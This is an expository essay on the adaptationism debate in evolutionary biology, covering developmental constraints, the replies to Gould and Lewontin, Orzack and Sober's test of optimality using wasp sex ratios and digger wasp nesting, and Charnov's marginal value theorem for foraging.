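Leaf spirals are an example of the opposite. In one arrangement, each leaf sits directly above the one five leaves earlier, after three turns around the stem. In another, it takes 55 leaves and 34 turns. These numbers come from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Other arrangements are rare. The American mathematician Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, proposed that these patterns evolved to stop leaves from shading one another. As the numbers get larger, the angle between successive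 leaves approaches about 137.5 degrees, at which no leaf would ever lie exactly above another. The biologist D'Arcy Thompson objected that the plants with the largest numbers, which come closest to this angle, are the rarest. Infinitely many other angles would also prevent exact overlap.

In 1977 Graeme Mitchison showed that Fibonacci leaf patterns follow from the way a stem grows, if each new leaf forms at the first place far enough from the growing tip and from the existing leaves. Leaves have to keep apart, but the Fibonacci numbers themselves need not serve a function. Karl Niklas then simulated how much sunlight plants with different patterns would catch. Some patterns caught less than others, but a plant could make up the loss by spacing its leaves further apart along the stem or tilting them differently. Niklas concluded that the leaf pattern was not strictly a developmental constraint,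 because it need not make the plant worse at catching light. Amundson replies that it is a constraint on form whether or not the plant can compensate for it.

A constraint on form reduces adaptation only if a body it rules out would have been fitter. This is usually hard to find out, because no one can measure the fitness of an animal that has never existed. For example, land vertebrates have a single bone in the upper part of each limb, and biologists are unlikely to learn whether two would have been better.

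The biologist Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment to show whether development constrains form. He imagined breeding a group of organisms for many generations with almost no selection and as many mutations as possible. If selection had been keeping existing forms distinct, the descendants should gradually fill the gaps between them, whereas most of the gaps should remain if development was responsible. Alberch expected most of them to remain, but real organisms could fall anywhere between the two outcomes.

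### Rival explanations, or part of every model?

Many optimality modellers answered that they already included constraints. In their 1986 book *Foraging Theory*, David Stephens and John Krebs considered an animal that does not feed as their model predicts. For example, a bird might take poor food when richer food is available because it cannot see the difference. Once a biologist discovers this limit and adds it to the model, the bird's choice may be the best one open to it. Stephens and Krebs also argued that biologists need a hypothesis about the best design before they have grounds to suspect a constraint.

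That account reasonably describes how someone might discover the bird's poor eyesight, but Amundson points out that it doesn't hold for constraints on form. Embryologists work out which arrangements of toes are possible by studying how limbs grow, without needing to know which arrangement would be most useful.

In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick traces part of the disagreement to the question "Why did this trait evolve?", which can mean at least two things. It can mean why the trait evolved rather than the other variants that arose, which selection can explain. It can also mean why the trait evolved rather than variants that never arose, which an optimality model cannot explain because it leaves those variants out from the start. A model that compares different ways of leaping might explain why kangaroos leap as they do, but not why they leap instead of running.

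Philosophers also disagree about whether a constraint can be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which causes have to be active processes, so constraints are only the background against which selection works, and another on which constraints are causes too, because a cause is anything whose absence would have changed the outcome. The philosopher Roger Sansom proposed measuring the contribution of constraints by comparing lineages that have a constraint with lineages that lack it.

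Potochnik sensibly suggests not counting the laws of physics and the broad limits of biology as rivals to selection, since every optimality model takes them for granted. But if a model's prediction is right only because the biologist has built in a limit peculiar to one species or group, then in her view the success does not show that selection was the only important cause.

### Is the female orgasm a by-product?

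Researchers disagree about whether the female orgasm is an adaptation or a by-product. The anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that women have orgasms because men do. Selection for the male orgasm is strong, since men who never have one do not reproduce. The tissue responsible for it appears in the embryo well before male and female bodies diverge, and both sexes keep it. Women could therefore have the capacity for orgasm even if it never added to their fitness, much as men have nipples. In 2005 the philosopher of science Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed the evidence for the competing explanations and found that it supported Symons.

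In adaptive accounts, selection acted on women directly, for instance because orgasm strengthened the bond between partners and so helped their children survive. Symons's account also involves selection, but on a different trait in men. The shared embryonic tissue shows how the female orgasm could have arisen as a by-product, but selection could still have favoured it later, as may have happened with the clam's windows. To support an adaptive account, biologists would need evidence that women who inherited a greater capacity for orgasm had more surviving children because of it.

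A researcher who starts by asking what the female orgasm is for may never consider Symons's explanation. As Novick notes, Lloyd has since argued that biologists should start by asking which evolutionary factors account for a trait, and leave open whether it has a function.

### The replies

Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, accepted much of the criticism. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), he called the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations "fully justified" and agreed that it was absurd to seek a separate use for every small part of an organism. But he thought the faults lay in how some people carried out the programme, and he doubted that most evolutionists worked that way.

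Mayr also defended replacing one failed adaptive explanation with another, arguing that scientists in every field try a new hypothesis when the old one fails. Researchers studying how birds find their way considered the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and no one accused them of telling stories. The comparison is only partly fair, because those researchers already knew that birds find their way and so there was a mechanism to find, whereas biologists often don't know in advance that a trait has a function.

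Mayr's best argument was that asking about function has led to many discoveries. William Harvey asked why there are valves in the veins, and this helped him discover that blood circulates. Mayr thought physiologists would probably still not know what the thymus and spleen do if they hadn't asked such questions. These discoveries are good evidence that the question is worth asking, especially about complicated organs, but weaker evidence that it is worth asking about the shape of a chin.

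Mayr also argued that biologists should try selection before chance. He wrote that they can establish that selection is probable by showing that it would favour the trait, but can probably never prove that a change happened by chance. His argument assumes part of what is in dispute, since Gould and Lewontin denied that a trait's usefulness is enough to show why it evolved. Drift can also be tested, because it leads to its own statistical expectations. In 2004, for example, Rebecca Ackermann and James Cheverud tested whether drift or selection better explained how the bodies of humans and their ancestors diversified.

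Finally, Mayr claimed that all the alternatives on Gould and Lewontin's list were ultimately based on natural selection. He was wrong about drift. Selection plays some part in the others, but it may not explain the feature in question. For instance, selection for rapid breeding explains why some beetles reproduce early, but their juvenile form results from how beetles develop.

Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith, two of the founders of optimality modelling, defended it in a 1990 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the paper for the standard reply to genetic obstacles, which is that new mutations eventually remove them, as the third allele did for the population stuck at 80 per cent. But Gould and Lewontin had already pointed out that a new mutation with an advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they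 are still rare.

A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time it arises, so it would have to arise about fifty times on average before it spread. Suppose it arises once in every hundred million gene copies. A population of a million animals has two million copies and would produce the mutation about once every 50 generations, so the wait would be roughly 2,500 generations. In a population of ten thousand, the wait would be roughly 250,000 generations. Parker and Maynard Smith's reply is therefore much stronger for large populations in stable environments, and it doesn't help at all if development cannot produce the required variant.

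The biologist David Queller replied with a parody, *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995). He argued that Gould and Lewontin had won readers over with metaphors and ridicule, and had told a story of their own about foolish adaptationists. He admitted that their charge had some truth. In the 1970s, biologists studying social behaviour used new theoretical tools to produce hypotheses faster than anyone could test them. Queller compared this to a gold rush, and thought that many of the hypotheses were turning out to be right as testing caught up. He saw no sign of a similar surge of work from the alternative Gould and Lewontin had recommended, an approach centred on whole body plans.

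Queller also presented the spandrels paper as part of a political attack on sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this historical account because the dispute is much older than sociobiology. In any case, Gould and Lewontin's motives don't affect whether Barash needed a control.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most sweeping reply. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he called adaptationist reasoning "the heart and soul of evolutionary biology" and said that displacing it would mean the collapse of modern biochemistry and medicine. The teacher who writes the biology blog Sandwalk (2011) asked students to discuss this passage, particularly in relation to molecular evolution. The claim is weakest there, because drift may explain much of the variation in DNA and proteins.

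Dennett later explained in a letter to Sandwalk that he wrote the book partly in response to how people outside biology had read Gould and Lewontin. For example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor had told him that the two had shown adaptationism to be "completely bankrupt". Dennett was right that this was a misreading, because Gould and Lewontin had asked biologists to consider more kinds of explanation, not to abandon selection.

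### What biologists took from the dispute

Potochnik reports that most biologists now accept the critique's main practical lessons, such as that they should build important constraints into their models and check that selection acts on a trait before modelling how it does so. They also compare species more often and more carefully. If ten related species with thick bills and a diet of hard seeds all inherited both features from one ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten that thick bills evolved for cracking seeds. Biologists developed statistical methods to correct for this, though mainly because of a separate debate about how to classify species.

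Other lessons had less effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an assessment from about 2010, complains that biologists were still calling traits optimal without naming any alternative explanation. Queller notes that many papers citing Gould and Lewontin listed their alternatives to adaptation, explained why none applied, and settled on an adaptive explanation. Some of those authors had presumably ruled out the alternatives properly, but a citation alone doesn't show which.

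Research on development grew, though its vocabulary changed. Brigandt's *From developmental constraint to evolvability* describes how constraint, a central idea in this work in the 1980s, gave way in the 1990s to evolvability, the capacity of organisms to produce variation that selection can use. One explanation is that biologists had used "constraint" mainly to criticise adaptationism, whereas evolvability gave them something positive to explain. Novick gives the example of fins and limbs. There are many kinds of each, but fins evolved into limbs only once. Some biologists attribute this to the gene networks that control development, because mutations can alter the edges of these networks more easily than the core. If so, selection could have shaped every fin and limb while development determined which changes were available to it.

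Philosophers now commonly distinguish three adaptationist claims: that selection explains most traits almost by itself, that looking for adaptations is the best way to begin research, and that adaptation is the most important thing for evolutionary biology to explain. Mayr defended the second and third but not the first. Judging the first requires testing many traits, and few studies have met the standard that Orzack and Sober set for such tests.

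Novick argues that the other two claims depend on the third. Suppose drift carries a small population across a valley of low fitness, and selection then takes it up a higher peak. An optimality model may predict the final trait correctly without mentioning drift. To conclude that selection explains the trait, one has to decide that the outcome matters more than how the population got there. Novick thinks biologists should stop ranking questions in this way, but acknowledges that others think such rankings help drive science. Biologists can reasonably find adaptation more interesting than anything else in evolution, but that does not make any particular trait more likely to be an adaptation.

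## How is a claim that a trait is optimal tested, and has any trait passed?

Biologists could settle only one of those three adaptationist claims by studying organisms, the claim that selection explains most traits almost by itself. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, calls this empirical adaptationism. He calls the other two explanatory adaptationism, which is about what biology most needs to explain, and methodological adaptationism, which is about how to begin research.

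None of the three implies another. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins treated apparent design as the great problem of biology, but he was not troubled by the neutral theory, which holds that drift explains most variation in DNA. On this view, selection might account for only 1 per cent of molecular change and still explain the part that matters. Dawkins wrote that non-adaptive change may matter only in "the boring parts of evolution". Motoo Kimura, who proposed the neutral theory, thought this too narrow, because a scientist's job is to find out what is true. George Williams combined the views differently. He favoured selective explanations but called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when they have to.

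Godfrey-Smith doubts that data could ever establish explanatory adaptationism, since which question in biology is most important depends partly on who is asking. People can judge methodological adaptationism by its track record. Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature, so it needs a test.

### Three claims about a single trait

The best-known proposal for a test is Orzack and Sober's, in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*. They begin with three claims that a biologist might make about a trait in a particular population:

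- U (for "ubiquitous"): natural selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- I (for "important"): natural selection was an important cause of the trait's evolution.
- O (for "optimal"): natural selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait's evolution, and the trait is locally optimal.

O implies I, and I implies U, but not the other way round. If a trait's advantage is too small to outweigh drift, U is true and I is false. For the gene that settles at a frequency of 80 per cent, I is true and O is false. Predicting that frequency requires considering selection, but the fittest type can't breed true, so most individuals are of a less fit type.

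"Locally optimal" means fittest among the variants available to the population. An elephant's size can be locally optimal even if elephants might escape predators more easily by flying, because no flying variant is available. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that O is true of most traits above the molecular level.

### The censored model

To test O, a biologist builds what Orzack and Sober call a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, migration, mutation pressure, genetic complications and any other evolutionary force. All optimality models are censored models. If the model predicts the trait so well that adding the missing forces would not noticeably improve the prediction, selection is a sufficient explanation.

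The prediction must match the measured value, within the error expected from a limited sample. It must also fit every individual equally well. To check this, the biologist has to measure the same individuals repeatedly or measure several members of each family line.

Orzack and Sober want data on individuals because a population's average can match a prediction even when no individual does. Suppose the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) for a tree is to grow tall with a probability of one half. If half the trees in a forest carry genes for always growing tall and the other half carry genes for always staying short, the forest has the predicted proportions, but no tree follows the predicted strategy. Selection may explain the proportions without explaining why one tree differs from its neighbour. Godfrey-Smith would not count such a forest against empirical adaptationism, since selection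 could be keeping the proportions steady. But even under his looser definition, the forest's average height would not show that each tree is optimal.

Most published tests check only the direction of a prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a female should produce 25 per cent sons, and every female in the population produces 40 per cent. Both figures are below 50 per cent, so selection has apparently pushed the population the way the model describes, and Orzack and Sober would accept I. They would reject O, because something has kept the females well away from 25 per cent. A test of direction can't detect this, because any figure below 50 per cent would pass, including figures predicted by quite different models.

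### How many sons should a mother have?

Sex ratios are good candidates for optimal traits because theory predicts exact numbers and the offspring are easy to count. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* calls the study of sex ratios one of the most successful areas of evolutionary biology, with supporting evidence from organisms as different as malaria parasites and fig wasps.

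In a large population that mates at random, selection favours equal investment in sons and daughters. Every child has one father and one mother, so if daughters outnumber sons, the average son has more children than the average daughter. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton worked out what selection favours when brothers compete with each other for mates.

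Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, restate Hamilton's assumptions. In each patch, *n* unrelated mothers lay the same number of eggs. Their young mate at random within the patch, each daughter once and each son possibly many times. The males then die, and the mated females fly off to lay eggs in new patches alongside females from anywhere in the population.

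Suppose two mothers in the same patch lay 100 eggs each, half of them sons. Each mother has 50 daughters, and her sons mate with half of the patch's 100 daughters, so her score, counting her daughters and her sons' mates, is 50 + 50 = 100. If one mother has 25 sons and 75 daughters instead, her sons are a third of the males in the patch and mate with a third of its 125 daughters, or about 42, so her score rises to 117. Her neighbour gains even more, but nearly all the mothers she is competing with are in other patches and still score 100, so having fewer sons will spread.

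To find where this stops, let one mother make a fraction *x* of her eggs sons while the others in her patch each make a fraction *z*. Counting in clutches, her score is her own daughters plus the daughters that her sons mate with:

*W* = (1 − *x*) + [*x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*z*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *z*)]

At the ESS, a mother who does what everyone else does (*x* = *z*) can't gain by changing *x* slightly. Setting the slope of *W* to zero at that point gives

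(*n* − 1)(1 − *z*) / (*nz*) = 1 + 1/*n*

The left side is what she gains from an extra son, through a larger share of the matings. The right side is what she loses, which is one daughter plus her sons' 1/*n* chance of mating with that daughter. Multiplying both sides by *nz* gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *z*) = (*n* + 1)*z*, and so

*z* = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*

With two mothers, the best proportion of sons is a quarter. If both have 25 sons, each scores 150, and a mother who switched to 20 or 30 would score about 149. With five mothers the best proportion is 40 per cent, and with very many it approaches one half, as in a population that mates at random. For a lone mother the formula gives zero. Hamilton pointed out that this can't be taken literally, because her daughters would have no one to mate with. She should have just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

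Hamilton's fraction needs a small correction for wasps. Their sons develop from unfertilised eggs and their daughters from fertilised ones, so mothers can control the sex of their young. This system also means that inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, so she should have slightly fewer sons than Hamilton's fraction predicts. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the corrected formula, which multiplies the fraction by (4*n* − 2)/(4*n* − 1) if every patch has *n* mothers.

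### Fig wasps

Fig wasps come close to meeting these assumptions. One or a few mated females enter a fig, lay their eggs and die inside. Their offspring mate in the fig before the daughters leave. A researcher can open a fig and count the dead mothers, the sons and the daughters. The typical figures in the table come from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

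| Mothers in the patch | Sons predicted, simple formula | Sons predicted, wasp formula | Sons in a typical fig wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (just enough to mate) | 0% (just enough to mate) | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | about 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | about 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% | – |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | about 50% |

The proportion of sons changes in the predicted direction, but the typical figures combine many species, and the correct prediction differs between them. The number of mothers varies from fig to fig, so how inbred a species is depends on how many mothers its figs usually have. The biologist Allen Herre derived a version of the formula that allows for this. In a species whose figs mostly have one mother, it predicts about 18 per cent sons when two mothers share a fig and 27 per cent when four do. If such a species produced the typical 25 and 40 per cent, it would not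 match the prediction.

Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West reviewed the fig wasp evidence in a 2001 book chapter. Millstein's *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a review of the book, reports that they found the model usually predicted the direction correctly but seldom the number. They also argued that neither result means much until someone has tested the model's assumptions, a requirement they added to Orzack and Sober's. For instance, if mothers in a real fig lay unequal numbers of eggs, a poor fit might result from the model's assumption that the numbers are equal rather than from a failure of selection.

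Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that people have exaggerated how close the fit is. Many of the studies averaged the sex ratio across the young of several mothers, so at best they could show that the group produced the right ratio. None investigated whether differences between mothers were heritable. The theory also doesn't yet make a testable numerical prediction for lone mothers. Across 39 species, lone mothers' broods averaged 12 per cent sons. This is more than the best available model predicts for broods of that size, presumably because each son can mate with fewer females than the model assumes.

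Mothers that share a fig may produce a higher proportion of sons simply because each lays fewer eggs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, studied five species and found that females tend to lay their sons first. When the researchers killed females after an hour of laying, 66 to 70 per cent of the offspring were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for females allowed to live out their lives. Mothers that share a fig get in each other's way and lay fewer eggs, so a higher proportion of their offspring are sons even if they take no account of how many other mothers are there.

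Selection could still have favoured the habit of laying sons first, because it requires little of the mother and gives roughly the right result. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate how much fitness a mother gains from a more precise sex ratio. Where all other mothers have half sons, a lone mother who has only 10 per cent sons gains 80 per cent in fitness, because she has 90 daughters per 100 offspring instead of 50. Adjusting the ratio to the number of mothers adds much less. In one of their examples, two mothers lay 210 eggs each and the best number of sons is 45, but a mother who has anywhere from 42 to 48 loses no more than about a thousandth of her fitness. If the other mother lays a few eggs fewer but has a few more sons, the best number shifts to 44. Greeff and Kjellberg therefore expect real wasps to vary, which makes strict optimality unlikely even for a trait under strong selection.

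### The same data, precise and scattered

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* describes its mating habits, which fit Hamilton's model well. The males can't fly, so they stay near the host and compete for the emerging females, which usually mate once and then leave.

In 1980 John Werren extended the model to a female that finds a host already containing another female's eggs. If she adds only a few eggs, her sons will have few brothers to compete with and plenty of unrelated females to mate with, so she should produce mostly sons. If she adds many, she should produce mostly daughters. Werren compared the predicted sex ratios with those of real broods.

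Other biologists described the results in incompatible ways. Randy Thornhill and John Alcock wrote that the data met the predictions with "incredible precision". Robert Trivers pointed readers to the close fit, next to a graph that omitted some of the points furthest from the curve. Egbert Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter". Orzack and Sober point out that none of these judgments means much, because nobody had said beforehand how large a mismatch would count as failure.

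Choosing a standard of fit is also difficult. The usual goodness-of-fit test divides by the number expected. Hamilton's formula predicts no sons for a lone mother, so a single son makes the mismatch infinite and the model fails automatically. A looser test might check only whether the observed ratios rise with the predicted ones. Orzack and Sober don't think there is a general solution, and ask researchers to say which test they used so that others can apply the same one.

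Orzack's own experiments on *Nasonia* fitted Werren's curve poorly. According to Potochnik, he proposed in 1986 that a female detects a chemical left by the previous mother and responds by laying more sons, but without much precision. If the previous mother's brood is small, the signal would be weak and the female might miss it. This would account for both the scatter and the general trend, though it needed evidence of its own.

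Orzack and his colleagues later did a fuller study of 12 strains from one wild population, each descended from a single female. They tested several females of each strain in three situations: alone, on a host that another female had already used, and laying eggs alongside different numbers of other females. For most strains, the models predicted the right trend in each situation but not the right numbers. When females laid together, no strain met the researchers' standard for a close enough match, which required the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between observed and optimal ratios to reach 0.95.

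The strains also differed significantly in how well they fitted the model. If selection had spread the best strategy through that population, all 12 strains should have had it. Orzack and Sober conclude that I is true of these sex ratios and O is not. They think the wasps' genetics probably hindered selection, but call this unproven.

A model can predict the direction of an effect correctly and still leave most of the variation unexplained, as Gardner and Hardy's results for another wasp, *Goniozus nephantidis*, show. Their model predicts that mothers sharing a host should have fewer sons if they are sisters. In an experiment with 123 broods, sisters produced about 10 per cent sons and unrelated females about 40 per cent. Yet the model accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation between broods, or 12 per cent when lone mothers were excluded. Hamilton's older formula, which ignores whether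 mothers are sisters, did worse than guessing the overall average for every brood.

Individual broods vary a good deal by chance, so even a perfect model might leave much of the variation unexplained. But the predicted averages didn't match the data either. For two sisters, the model predicts about 6 per cent sons, while the curve that Gardner and Hardy fitted to the data gives about 13 per cent. The model also fitted best assuming no inbreeding, which is unlikely given how the wasps live. More realistic levels of inbreeding would make the predicted share of sons even lower.

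### The digger wasps of New Hampshire

Orzack and Sober examined hundreds of tests, drawn from seven journals and from many of the studies that optimality modellers cited as successes. They found only two sets of studies that both checked the model's numerical predictions and compared individuals. These were the work on *Nasonia* strains and a study of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which Jane Brockmann and Richard Dawkins published in two 1979 papers, one of them with Alan Grafen.

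A female digger wasp needs a burrow, which she stocks with katydids (relatives of crickets) before laying an egg. She can dig one herself or enter another female's. Entering saves her the digging, but one female may drive the other out, so how well each choice works depends on what other wasps are doing. A female makes about a dozen such decisions in her six weeks of adult life. The researchers built a model to find the mixture of digging and entering that no alternative could beat.

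In a New Hampshire population, the observed mixture was close to the predicted one. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the mismatch between observed and expected counts, was 0.608 with one degree of freedom, below the 3.84 above which statisticians usually reject a model. Chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large more than 40 per cent of the time. The females did not differ significantly in how often they dug and entered, so the population did not seem to be made up of some females that only dig and others that only enter. Orzack and Sober conclude that O is a reasonable description of nesting behaviour in this population.

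Brockmann and her colleagues concluded that they could not reconcile the same model with data from a population in Michigan. The trait that passed is therefore the nesting behaviour of one population of digger wasps, not of digger wasps in general.

Even the New Hampshire result is weaker than it sounds, because a dozen decisions are too few to distinguish a wasp that enters other burrows 30 per cent of the time from one that does so 50 per cent of the time. Finding no differences is good evidence that the wasps were alike only if the study was large enough to detect them. Orzack and Sober acknowledge the general problem that measuring too few individuals makes a model look better than it is, and they ask for common standards on how many to measure.

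Orzack and Sober also suggested that the human sex ratio would pass. Men and women are about equally common when they begin to have children, as the theory for large populations predicts, and comparisons of families had found no genetic variation in the trait. The equal numbers might instead result from the way sperm form, half with an X chromosome and half with a Y. Orzack and Sober reply that more boys than girls are born, so that mechanism alone may not explain the ratio. Their reply weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a species whose sex ratio could not vary would also show no genetic variation.

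### Could anyone add up the results?

Orzack and Sober hoped biologists would properly test 40 or 50 different traits, which they thought might take about ten years. If 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be locally optimal, they would accept adaptationism. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, notes that after 28 years nobody had completed these tests.

In *Testing Adaptationism*, a comment that first appeared in 1996, the philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher (2017) call both the definition of adaptationism and the method of testing it "seriously flawed". As Godfrey-Smith reports, they argued that the test favours adaptationism, because it counts a good fit as support for a selection-only model even if a drift-only model would fit just as well. Orzack and Sober had written that a tie calls for more evidence, but they left this out of their main description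 of the test. The criticism is fair, and easy to meet by testing the rival models too.

Godfrey-Smith suggests comparing a selection model with a drift model that has the same number of adjustable quantities, to see which predicts better. Empirical adaptationism would pass this test if the selection model predicted better in most cases. Matching the number of adjustable quantities makes the comparison fairer, because a model that includes selection, drift and genetics has more of them than one with selection alone. It will usually fit existing data better, partly by matching chance features of the sample that won't recur.

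He also recommends comparing species. If a species looks more like one that shares its way of life than like a closer relative that lives differently, selection has apparently overridden ancestry. Such comparisons can indicate how powerful selection is but can't show that a trait is optimal, so Orzack and Sober found them less useful.

Brandon and Rausher also objected that the test doesn't specify how far back to look. For example, the fittest of three variants might disappear by chance while it is still rare, and selection might then spread the second fittest. A biologist who starts the analysis after that loss will miss the role of drift and conclude that selection alone explains the outcome. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting from the time when all the relevant variants existed.

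Zhang accepts this for single traits but argues that it makes a total hard to interpret. In a laboratory experiment that began in 1988, bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which researchers noticed in 2003. Coelacanths, which are deep-sea fish, may have been adapting their eyes to dim blue light for 200 million years. Orzack and Sober's method would count each of these as one result.

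Choosing the traits is harder still because, as Zhang points out, no list exists from which to draw them at random. Biologists don't agree on whether the eyes of different species are one trait or many, and they have never identified most features of most organisms as traits. If they had a list, 50 traits would be plenty. If 45 of those proved optimal, biologists could be fairly confident that the true proportion was between about 79 and 96 per cent. If they tested only the traits they have already studied, the results would partly reflect which projects attracted funding. The choice would also depend on the biologist's interests, since someone looking for good design will tend to choose different traits from someone interested in drift.

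The answer may also depend on how wide a range of forms one considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith that adaptationism may be right for a narrow range but wrong for a wide one. Selection may well have found the best among slightly different versions of an existing animal, but most imaginable animals have never existed, often because of constraints.

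Zhang concludes that biologists should stop asking which cause of evolution is generally the most important and ask instead how the causes interact. His objections to an overall score for nature are convincing, but they do not affect tests of a single trait in a single population, such as the digger wasp study.

### Why most biologists need only the weak use

Few researchers have tried to meet Orzack and Sober's standard, and Potochnik argues that most researchers had no need to. She distinguishes a strong and a weak use of optimality models. In the strong use, a biologist claims that the model includes all the important causes of a trait, so that selection alone explains it. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly describes the part that selection played.

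The strong use requires an accurate prediction and separate checks on everything that went into it, since two mistaken assumptions can cancel out and still give an accurate prediction. Geoff Parker made such a check in his 1970 work on dung flies. Males wait for females at cowpats. Females prefer fresh cowpats, so each male has to decide when to move on. Some leave early and some late, in a regular pattern. Parker measured how often females arrived at cowpats of different ages and how long males took to find a new one. These measurements confirmed that, given this pattern, males that left early and males that stayed late had the same opportunities to mate, so no male could do better by changing his timing. To establish O, one would also need to know whether individual flies differed consistently in how long they stayed.

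The weak use also needs evidence that the trait is heritable, that selection is acting on it, and that the model includes options the organism could really have. To check heritability, biologists can raise, under the same conditions, animals from populations that differ in the trait and see whether the difference persists. A wildly wrong prediction counts against a model even in its weak use. A moderate mismatch doesn't, because drift, genetics or a recent change in the environment may have kept the trait from reaching the predicted value.

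Potochnik infers biologists' aims from what they test, which is usually whether a model describes selection correctly and rarely whether the trait has reached its optimum. The evolutionary biologists Jon Seger and William Stubblefield said much the same in 1996. Sometimes biologists have a more modest aim and use a model only to find out whether selection could, in principle, have produced the trait.

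This is enough for many questions. Fig wasps have many more daughters than sons because brothers compete for mates, so selection favours daughters. That explanation doesn't depend much on whether a mother with one neighbour has 21 or 25 per cent sons. Orzack himself thought Hamilton's model was useful for *Nasonia* even though its predictions failed, because it indicated the likely direction of selection and which features of the data needed another explanation.

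Establishing only the weak claim doesn't show that the animal does the best it can. No number of such successes would establish adaptationism either. As Potochnik says, they would show that selection often plays a part in how traits evolve, which most of adaptationism's critics never denied.

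## Do animals gather as much as they can?

Almost every animal needs food to survive and breed, so anyone who predicted behaviour from usefulness alone would expect animals to gather as much food as they can. Biologists have tested a more careful version of that prediction with optimal foraging theory, a family of optimality models. Most of these models assume that animals gather energy at the highest rate available to them, usually measured as energy gained per minute, averaged over a long period. The models predict how long an animal will feed in one place and which foods it will pass up.

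### When to leave a berry bush

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a place where food is running low. A bird that eats berries from scattered bushes finds the first berries on each bush quickly and the last ones slowly. If it leaves too early, it spends too much time flying between bushes, and if it leaves too late, it wastes time looking for the last few berries. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, the bird gathers food fastest if it leaves when its rate of gain on a bush has fallen to its average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

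To derive this, let *g*(*t*) be the amount of food the bird gets from a bush in *t* minutes, and let *T* be the flying time between bushes. Its average rate is

*R* = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

An extra minute at the bush raises this average if it brings in more than the average minute does, and lowers it if it brings in less. At the best leaving time the two are equal. Setting the slope of *R* to zero gives the same condition:

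*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

The left side is the current rate of gain and the right side is the average rate. *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) shows the result as a graph of the food gained against the time since the bird left the last bush. The slope of a straight line from the starting point to a point on the curve is the average rate if the bird leaves at that point. The steepest such line touches the curve at the best moment to leave.

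Suppose the share of a bush's berries that the bird has eaten after *t* minutes is *t*/(*t* + 4), so that it eats half of them in four minutes. Its current rate of gain is 4/(*t* + 4)². Setting this equal to the average rate gives 4(*t* + *T*) = *t*(*t* + 4), which simplifies to *t*² = 4*T*. The bird therefore does best by staying for 2√*T* minutes, where *T* is the travel time in minutes.

| Flying time between bushes | Best stay | Berries eaten | Average rate, and rate on leaving |
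|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 60% | 4% of a bush per minute |
| 36 minutes | 12 minutes | 75% | 1.6% of a bush per minute |

Even a bird that gathers food as fast as possible leaves 40 per cent of the berries behind when the next bush is nine minutes away.

In this example, staying too long lowers a bird's average rate less than leaving too early by the same amount. With nine minutes of flying, a bird that stays for nine minutes instead of the best six lowers its rate by only about 4 per cent. If it stays for 12 minutes it loses 11 per cent, the same as if it left after three. A bird that can't time its departures precisely would therefore do well to aim a little late.

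If some bushes are richer than others, the bird should leave each one when its rate of gain falls to the same level, which means staying longer at the rich ones. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory: Up, Down, and Sideways*, points out that the theorem describes the result of good behaviour rather than the rule an animal follows. The bird need not calculate anything, and giving up after a certain time without finding a berry might come close enough. But the theorem assumes that the animal behaves as if it knew how rich the habitat is, and that nothing except food affects when it should leave.

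### The right direction and the wrong number

The theorem predicts that animals will stay longer in each patch of food when the next patch is harder to reach. Stephens found that this held almost everywhere researchers had looked, with two exceptions, and thought it might be the most general result from two decades of modelling animal behaviour.

The predicted times have done much worse. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reviewed 26 studies that compared predicted and observed stays. In 23 of them the animals missed the prediction. They erred mostly by staying too long in 19 of those studies, mostly by leaving too early in two, and about equally in both directions in the other two. In seven more studies the animals' behaviour could not have matched the predicted numbers, but Nonacs could not tell in which direction they had erred.

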